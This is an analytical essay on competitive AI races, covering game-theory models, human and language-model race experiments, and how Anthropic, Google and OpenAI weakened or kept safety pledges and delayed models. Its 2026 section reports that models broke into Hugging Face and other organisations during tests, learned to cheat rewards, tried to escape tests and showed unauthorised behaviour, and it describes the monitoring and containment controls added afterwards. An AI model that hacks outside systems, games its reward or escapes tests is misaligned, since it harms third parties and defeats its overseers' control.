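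Two developers are therefore better off both being safe than both being unsafe when *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But safe behaviour spreads through the population only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), because a safe developer does so badly against an unsafe one. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two thresholds, all developers would gain from safety, but they tend to copy the unsafe strategy. Below 33 percent, unsafe development is the better outcome in the model because it delivers the prize sooner.

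*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of discouraging unsafe development. The first is a blanket rule that punishes all unsafe developers, which also suppresses unsafe development when the risk is low and such development is beneficial in the model. The second lets two developers agree before the race to be safe. A developer that refuses may take risks without penalty, but one that agrees and then breaks its word faces a sanction from its partner or from an outside institution, such as the European Union.

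When partners do the punishing, the most common strategy depends on the risk. At low risk, developers refuse to commit and develop unsafely. At intermediate risk, they commit, keep their word to partners who also commit, and punish those who cheat. At high risk, they develop safely without any agreement. The regulator doesn't need to know how dangerous the technology is, which is an advantage when the technology is new.

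Commitments work less well when punishment slows the punisher too much or the cheat too little. In one simulation, punishment reduces a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, and few developers cheat. If punishing stops the punisher completely, some developers make the commitment and ignore it. An institution can punish a cheat without slowing the other developer, but if its sanction slows the cheat only to the speed of a safe developer, more unsafe behaviour remains at intermediate risk. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation instead, though the evidence on reputation described earlier gives only limited support for relying on this.

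The case against blanket regulation depends on whose losses the model counts. In the commitment model, the careless winner loses its gains in a disaster, but nobody outside the race is harmed. A technology with a 30 percent chance of disaster can therefore count as a beneficial innovation, which no government would accept if the disaster could kill bystanders. Including such harm in the model would shrink the range in which blanket rules do damage, and might eliminate it.

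The result also gives little support to most existing safety pledges, because companies make them to the public without their rivals' agreement. In the model, a commitment takes effect only if both sides accept it, and someone can slow down a developer that breaks it. Han and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which the chance to make commitments helped people cooperate, but those experiments involved other social dilemmas.

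### People in a simulated race

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later summary of these models, acknowledges that the models included only developers who were entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Real people can respond to what a rival does, so for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paid volunteers play an online race in pairs, each representing a company. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

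In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and if the players were level, they shared the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, always more for Unsafe than for Safe.

The winner then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. Players could see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk, but they had no way to make promises.

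Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. A single Unsafe move was still tempting at every maximum risk level. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, it would win the whole prize, and it carried only a 10 percent risk even when the maximum was 90 percent.

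The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the early results. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference from the other groups in a simple comparison. But these players took part months later, and 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, so the lower risk may not have caused it.

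### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han did not confirm their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to make the move their rival had just made. In a model without interactions between the variables, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The association was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs. They acknowledge that these analyses can't establish that one player's move caused the other's.

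The evidence on falling behind is much less consistent. The table shows how a player's lead related to its next move in the two fullest models, one of which also controls for the player's first move. A negative number means that players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe.

| Moves in the previous round | Without first move | With first move |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |
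| Own Safe, rival's Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
| Own Unsafe, rival's Safe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

The last three rows are sums of the published coefficients, and the paper does not report whether they differ significantly from zero. Players who were behind after two Safe moves seem to have chosen Unsafe more often, but this association is barely significant in one of the two models and not significant in the other. The association reverses after a player's own Unsafe move. In a simpler model without interactions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

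"Drives" in the paper's title is too strong because it implies a cause. The researchers did not assign anyone to fall behind, and a player's position depended on the same choices the study was meant to explain. The more consistent finding is that players matched their rivals. This could make caution spread as well as recklessness, because players were also more likely to choose Safe after a rival did.

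### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (August 2026) had seven language models play the two-player game, each against copies of itself, and compared them with the human players. The five models from OpenAI and Google are smaller, cheaper versions, although the subtitle calls all seven frontier models.

The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict each group's next move from the player's last move, its rival's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. The last column shows how much of the prediction depended on the rival's last move.

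| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight of rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move, so similar averages can result from different policies. Predictions of people's moves were only slightly better than chance, so the 48 percent weight is a large share of a small improvement. Claude Opus 5's 43 percent weight is also misleading, because the model chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its copy's last move therefore mostly indicated the level of risk.

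People also played in more varied ways. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns, all of which people used. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95 percent of cases.

Instructions affected how the models played far more than attitudes to risk had affected how people played. The instructions described a company's executive at one of six points on a scale from cautious to risk-seeking. Changing the description from most cautious to most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points across the seven models tested, two of which were not in the main comparison. A model's behaviour in the game therefore can't be treated as a fixed preference for safety.

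It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The main comprehension test used an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent. The newer models may have understood more, but the study does not establish how well they would have done.

The researchers then extended the race to three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither shows the steady increase in danger that *Racing to the Precipice* usually predicts as players are added. But this is a weak test of the prediction, because the payoffs and prompts also changed with the number of players.

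With no added description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 percent of decisions when it was in last place and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. With a risk-seeking executive, the figures were 50 and 63 percent. This reversal may occur because players who often choose Unsafe also tend to take the lead. The same problem affects the human results.

### From players to companies

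A formal model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which helps identify the facts about an industry that are worth measuring. In *Racing to the Precipice*, these include the size of a company's lead and how badly it would fare in second place. In the commitment model, they include how much the punisher loses by punishing a company that breaks its word. Neither model can provide these figures for an actual company, and the probabilities of disaster in the tables above are not forecasts.

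The experiments add evidence about behaviour, but under conditions that differ from a company's. Participants played for a few pounds and decided alone within two minutes. A developer's decision to delay a model can take months and involve managers, engineers, lawyers and investors, some of whom may object to taking risks. Players also saw every Unsafe move their rival made, whereas companies usually can't check how thoroughly a rival tested its model. Companies might copy fewer unsafe decisions because they don't know about them, or they might assume the worst and cut precautions anyway.

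Losing was also unusually safe, because the player who came second kept its earnings from each round and nobody could go out of business. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, deliberately staying half a step behind an Unsafe rival could even earn a player more than matching the rival from the start, because only winners could suffer a setback. By contrast, developers who say they can't risk pausing fear that second place will ruin them and that a careless winner will harm everyone.

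Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time with no vital interest at stake, so people don't need a threat to their survival to take risks in a race. But because the participants had never promised to be safe, their choices don't show how readily they would have broken a promise.

A modified experiment could test whether players keep their promises until their vital interests are threatened. Some pairs would promise to choose Safe before starting, while others would make no promise. For half the pairs in each group, a player who fell two steps behind would be eliminated and lose all their earnings. If the vital-interest condition is right, players who had promised should keep choosing Safe when falling behind cannot eliminate them, and switch to Unsafe when they are about to be eliminated. If they broke their promises just as often in both versions, ordinary competition would be enough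 to make them break their promises.

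## AI safety pledges that were weakened

Unlike the players in these experiments, AI developers have made public promises and then had to compete with one another. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about testing their models, securing them and informing the public. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

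### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 items and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

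OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was a little over half. The web page of the conference proceedings gives it as 52 percent and the paper's abstract as 54 percent, while the individual company scores average 52.5. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies at zero. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9 percent for this commitment, but the average can't be that high if eleven companies scored zero and none scored more than two thirds.)

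A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and a company may protect its model weights well but keep the details from potential thieves. A zero could also mean that a company never started on a task, or that it stopped to keep up with its rivals. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so they cannot tell these last two cases apart. To do so, they would need evidence that a company had a practice and gave it up under competitive pressure.

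High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for helping people identify AI-generated audio and images, but eight of the 16 made no models that produce either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored 74 percent on average, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. If competition were the main reason for poor scores, the leading companies should have scored lower than the others. But they also had more staff and money, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the early signatories already did. Some commitments, such as "advancing privacy", were so vague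 that a company could hardly have broken them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was much more precise. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards failed to keep up with its models. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

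The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy made almost no allowance for competition. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to be dangerous. The policy allowed one exception, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult government authorities before loosening its rules, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. This exception is close to the rule on necessity in international law. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would have made its safety promise less dangerous for the company to keep.

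In October 2024 Anthropic reversed its position on rivals by adding the clause that let it lower its safeguards if a less careful rival passed a danger threshold or was about to. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. In that case it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The company put this clause in a footnote and left it out of its summary of the most notable changes, where it said that its commitment to adequate safeguards remained. The new governance section no longer mentioned saving for a pause.

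In March 2025 Anthropic kept the clause about rivals but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models that reached the level below, saying this added needless complexity. In May 2025, the month it first put its level 3 safeguards into operation, it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by employees with privileged access to model weights. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model, which a few thefts would hardly affect.

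Anthropic did not attribute either of the 2025 changes to competition, although rivals may still have influenced them. Both changes resemble the gradual weakening that organisational theorists expect.

The central promise remained through all three revisions. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still promised to pause training if it could not meet the security standard, and to delete a model's weights if no lesser measure was adequate. It expected the standard to require about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Anthropic went ahead with the level 3 safeguards and later described their cost as reasonable, so the pledge held under at least this much pressure.

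### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic gave three reasons for withdrawing the promise to pause. The first was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end.

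Anthropic's second reason was that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. It had hoped they would act as models became more dangerous. Its third reason was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies.

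Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer for its article *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its early promises would lead to legislation or a treaty. He also thought that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others continued, its warnings about the risks would lose credibility.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, reports that Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version. He argued that the old policy discouraged honesty. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company would have to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so staff had a reason to conclude that it hadn't.

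Karnofsky's argument is plausible because Anthropic judged its own tests. But Anthropic reports that it applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases, so it does not seem to have given in to the temptation he describes while the safeguards were affordable. Having outsiders judge the tests could have reduced that temptation while keeping the promise in place, though Anthropic says that no well-established organisations do this kind of review yet.

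Like the states that left the mine ban early, Anthropic gave up its promise before the situation it feared had arisen. Those states could not have left during a war, whereas Anthropic could amend its policy at any time. But if it had waited until a model crossed a threshold, the same amendment would have looked much more like a breach. The company said it preferred to change the policy before reaching the higher levels, and that defining those levels loosely enough to make compliance easy would have undermined the policy's purpose.

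The clause about rivals already covered a competitor that raced ahead without safeguards, but not the possibility that Anthropic would reach a higher level first and be unable to meet the requirements. The company might then have had to pause indefinitely. A promise with no time limit can threaten a company's survival even if a short pause would not. For example, if each month of a pause carried a 2 percent risk of collapse or forced sale, the total risk would be about 11 percent for a six-month pause and about 52 percent for a three-year pause.

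### Whether to withdraw a promise that nobody expects to keep

Williams and Freund, who write for themselves rather than for GovAI, think Anthropic had three options: pause as promised, keep the promise but use the clause about rivals to avoid pausing, or withdraw the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because pausing would have left Anthropic behind, and using the clause would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. They think companies in general should be honest about their constraints rather than keep commitments they won't follow. People who rely on such commitments may also fail to look for other protection.

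There is a good argument against withdrawing the promise, which Williams and Freund partly accept. A company that half expects to break a promise still faces criticism, and perhaps regulation, if it does. Withdrawing the promise removes most of that penalty. A pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Anthropic is unlikely to convince them by admitting in a report that a model is dangerous while justifying its release. Williams and Freund were less troubled by this loss than other critics, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

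Critics also dispute that the promise was impossible to keep. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, grants that Anthropic's reasoning makes sense on its own terms, but argues that it would be more accurate for the company to say it "will not" commit to certain practices than that it "cannot". The evidence in the RAND report supports "cannot" for the strictest security requirements. But Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not meet its requirements, and it could always have paused. It would have been more accurate to say that keeping the promise would have meant giving up too much.

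Semafor reports that a board member preferred flexible responses over having the company tie itself to the mast. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that the Sirens' song will change his mind and make him want to steer towards them. The comparison therefore works better as an argument for the old policy.

Anthropic could also have kept more of its promise, for example by limiting any pause to a fixed number of months. Williams and Freund suggest other undemanding commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. The company did keep its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

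Williams and Freund describe the main change as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because it can now continue with the weaker safeguards when it would previously have had to keep the strict ones.

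Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, and a fourth time in July. The contents page of the July version still lists an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023. But two of the largest developers changed important promises a year before Anthropic did.

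### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It promised not to build AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. But it said it would continue to help armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

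Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. In a company blog post explaining the new principles, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Google replaced the list of forbidden uses with general undertakings, including appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A breach of these undertakings is harder to recognise than a breach of a weapons ban, because a company has much more freedom to decide what counts as appropriate oversight.

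The reasons Manyika and Hassabis gave concern the security of democratic countries, so Google may have sincerely weighed one duty against another, as Morgenthau thought governments should. But neither man claimed that the pledge endangered Google. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Even the full $200 million would be less than 0.1 percent of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, though future military business could be worth far more.

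Breaking the promise may also have become less risky for Google. The company made it to satisfy its staff, but in 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. If managers no longer feared a revolt like the one in 2018, they might have dropped the pledge for even a modest gain.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. On 15 April 2025, six months after Anthropic introduced its clause about rivals, OpenAI published a new version with a similar clause. It allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would make the world more dangerous and limit what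 its own safeguards could achieve.

OpenAI set four conditions for this adjustment. It must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This clause is stricter than Anthropic's, which let Anthropic act when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold and did not require it to stay more careful than the rival.

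Even so, the least careful developer can affect how careful OpenAI has to be. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse, while a rival's stop 20. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 25 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent such a large reduction, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it did.

OpenAI made an unconditional pledge conditional when it added the clause, but it did not lower any safeguard at the time. In July 2025 it decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and switched on the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic notes that some other companies have adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own. A company that prepares for a rival's carelessness may therefore continue to strengthen its own protections.

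### How much danger the companies faced

All three companies cited competition in some form, but none was close to losing its existence or independence when it changed its promise.

| Change | Position and finances | Danger from keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | A leading developer. Alphabet had made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, on revenue of $350 billion. | No plausible threat to its existence or independence. |
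| OpenAI, April 2025 | A leading developer that was losing money. It had just announced funding of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. | No near-term threat. OpenAI did not claim that a rival had already met the clause's condition. |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A leading developer. It had raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion. | No near-term threat, but a long pause might have become dangerous. |

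OpenAI and Anthropic depended much more on outside investors than Google did. Part of OpenAI's new funding was conditional on a corporate reorganisation, and both companies needed far more computing power for later models. The week Anthropic changed its policy, Transformer reported that OpenAI had raised another $110 billion. A company that paused development for a year or more could have struggled to raise money against such a rival. But Anthropic had not yet had to pause, and its investors had just shown their confidence in it.

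None of the three changes fits the strict vital-interest condition. Google's is the clearest example of a company changing a pledge for less than a vital interest, since the pledge threatened at most some of its business and influence. OpenAI's clause addresses a future rival that might make its safeguards less useful, which is a reason to reconsider the safeguards but not a threat to the company. Anthropic's change could fit the extended condition, which also covers dangers that an actor expects later. But Anthropic mainly argued that the world would be less safe if careful developers fell behind, and it did not show that a pause would probably have destroyed the company.

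Anthropic faced a more immediate danger that same week. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given it a deadline to let the armed forces use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to Transformer, the government could have labelled the company a supply chain risk or used emergency powers to make it comply. The day before the deadline, Amodei refused to lift the company's restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

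Anthropic could have lost contracts and customers if the Pentagon had carried out its threat, but the threat did not clearly endanger the company's existence. If Anthropic had decided only by how large and immediate the danger was, it should have been more willing to give up these restrictions than its promise to pause. It may have seen the restrictions as more central to its identity, or expected its staff to punish it more severely for giving them up. It also had less to lose to competitors by refusing, because it could keep developing and selling its models, while a pause would have stopped development.

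## AI developers that delayed or withheld models in 2026

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms within days of withdrawing its promise to pause. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also delayed or withheld models they could have trained or sold sooner. This would surprise realists who, like Waltz, expect competition to weaken restraint regardless of what leaders believe.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Duration | Stated reason | Known cost |
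|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic withholds Mythos from general release | About four months | Too dangerous for the public | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| February | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | No end date | Objections to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Pentagon contracts and a label as a supply chain risk |
| Summer | OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks | Its models' attack on Hugging Face | Unknown |
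| Summer | Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, one of them during a British government test | Unknown |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Unknown |
| November | Anthropic postpones its next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Security of model weights, and alignment | Unknown |

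### What the companies gave up

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but gave it to partners, who used it to find and fix security holes in software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The technology blog Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

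The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused its terms. The news aggregator Particle News reported in June that the Pentagon had also ended its contracts with the company and that Anthropic was contesting these measures in court. It put Anthropic's annualised revenue in February at roughly $14 billion, so a contract worth up to $200 million was at most about 1.4 percent of a year's revenue. Annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by June, despite the risk that the label would frighten away other customers. Anthropic and other developers later signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves.

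OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies then paused some training and blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Models can learn to earn the reward by cheating. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes and automatically stops the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

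OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main product.

Amodei announced the delay in Anthropic's pretraining (the first stage of training, which produces the base model) on 30 November. StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that the start moved from November to January and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic may postpone it again if its safety work has not progressed enough by then. Meanwhile, it is continuing small-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期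 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic also postponed the general release of some newer models because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling such delays "costly" but gives no figure.

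### Releases that went ahead

Google did not slow down, releasing four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) in roughly seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google announced the fourth, Neon, on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), the same month Anthropic had planned to start pretraining. Anthropic did not cancel its delay in response. But Google claimed only third place for Neon on a widely used index of model performance, so its release may have put little pressure on the leaders.

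Anthropic kept releasing models too. On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace, it launched Claude Opus 5.5. The launch followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The listing raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to an Associated Press story in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

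Anthropic delayed a future model while it continued to sell its current ones. The delay matters because models less than six months old earned more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* describes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. A six-week delay to one training run may not disrupt that cadence if the company has enough other models ready.

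### Whether the delay was real

Outsiders never saw the original November date, and they may not see when pretraining begins. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's own statements are the only evidence for both dates, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. If so, it would have presented an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice.

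The best evidence that Anthropic did not invent the delay after missing its date is that it had disclosed the delay to investors before November. In its public prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic said that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which draws on Reuters, adds that the company warned of lost revenue and of falling behind competitors. Even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

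The legal risk makes an outright lie unlikely, but it does much less to prevent a flattering description. A company could truthfully say that it moved a start date without mentioning that its chips would have arrived late or that it expected the date to slip. The prospectus attributed the delay to the need to protect model weights and other intellectual property from theft, while Amodei's essay also cited alignment. Anthropic may have widened its aims in November, or may have given investors only the reason that concerned them most.

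Internal schedules from before the decision would help settle the matter, as would records of how Anthropic used its computing power from November to January. If the chips reserved for pretraining went straight to making other models more capable, Anthropic gave up less by delaying than it seems. Between August and October, the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to study how fast the company's models were improving. An evaluator with similar access could check whether the original date was firm.

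Another commenter on LessWrong expects that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That is plausible if the deception is crude, since the employees Anthropic reassigned know whether their work changed. It is less plausible if the doubt is about when the pause started, which only a few managers may understand.

### Fear of liability or attack

Even if the delays were real, a company might have chosen them for its own protection, and this explains the summer pauses well. An agent that breaks into another company's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits, and a developer that can't control its agents during tests will struggle to sell them to businesses. Both companies paused the kind of work that had gone wrong and spent part of the time on controls. The same concern could explain why OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its authority is defective as well as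 dangerous.

It also explains part of Anthropic's pretraining delay. Anyone who stole the weights could use the model without paying to train it, so better security protects Anthropic's investment. The company also had reason to worry about liability because, according to its prospectus, four of its models had reached outside computer systems during tests. One had obtained an individual's personal data.

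Fear less fully explains Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. The company would have faced blame if criminals had used the model, but it gave up a large commercial advantage to avoid a loss that might have fallen mostly on others. Fear does not explain Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, because refusing increased the company's legal and financial risks.

What Anthropic does in January may be better evidence of why it delayed pretraining. If it finishes its security work but keeps waiting because it is dissatisfied with alignment, fear of theft can't explain the longer wait. If it starts pretraining as soon as the weights are secure, alignment probably mattered less than Amodei suggested.

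### Reputation

Anthropic had reason to want better publicity in November. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. According to Tech Trenches, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and more than a hundred people had protested in San Francisco.

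Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came shortly before or after a product launch or a financing event, but admits that it can't prove anyone timed them. Anthropic launched models and raised money so often that year that many warnings would have fallen near one of these events by chance. It is more telling that the company described the same delay as a risk to investors in its October prospectus and as evidence of responsibility in its November essay.

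Anthropic withheld Mythos for about two months before announcing the model, and Amodei wrote about the lost lead only in October. This timing counts somewhat against the view that Anthropic acted only for its reputation, since a company with that motive would have publicised its largest sacrifices promptly. A shortage of computing power is another possible explanation. Particle News reported in June that customer demand had strained Anthropic's supply, so serving Mythos to everyone might have been difficult even if the model had been harmless.

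Reputation explains the summer pauses better. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Managers who ignored the letter could have lost valuable staff. Nolan writes that the two companies seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

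Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon was public, so it could have impressed employees and customers who disliked military surveillance. To tell whether Anthropic acted from conviction or to win their approval, a researcher would need to know what it offered in private. Records of the negotiations might show whether it was willing to accept the same uses under a vaguer contract.

### Rules that burden rivals

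In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", the shaping of rules to benefit the companies they regulate. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's fears were sincere. Tech Trenches makes a similar charge to Sacks's about the November essay, arguing that a company with $81 billion from a share sale can afford the testing and waiting periods Amodei wants the law to require, while a laboratory trying to catch up would face the same expense with far less money.

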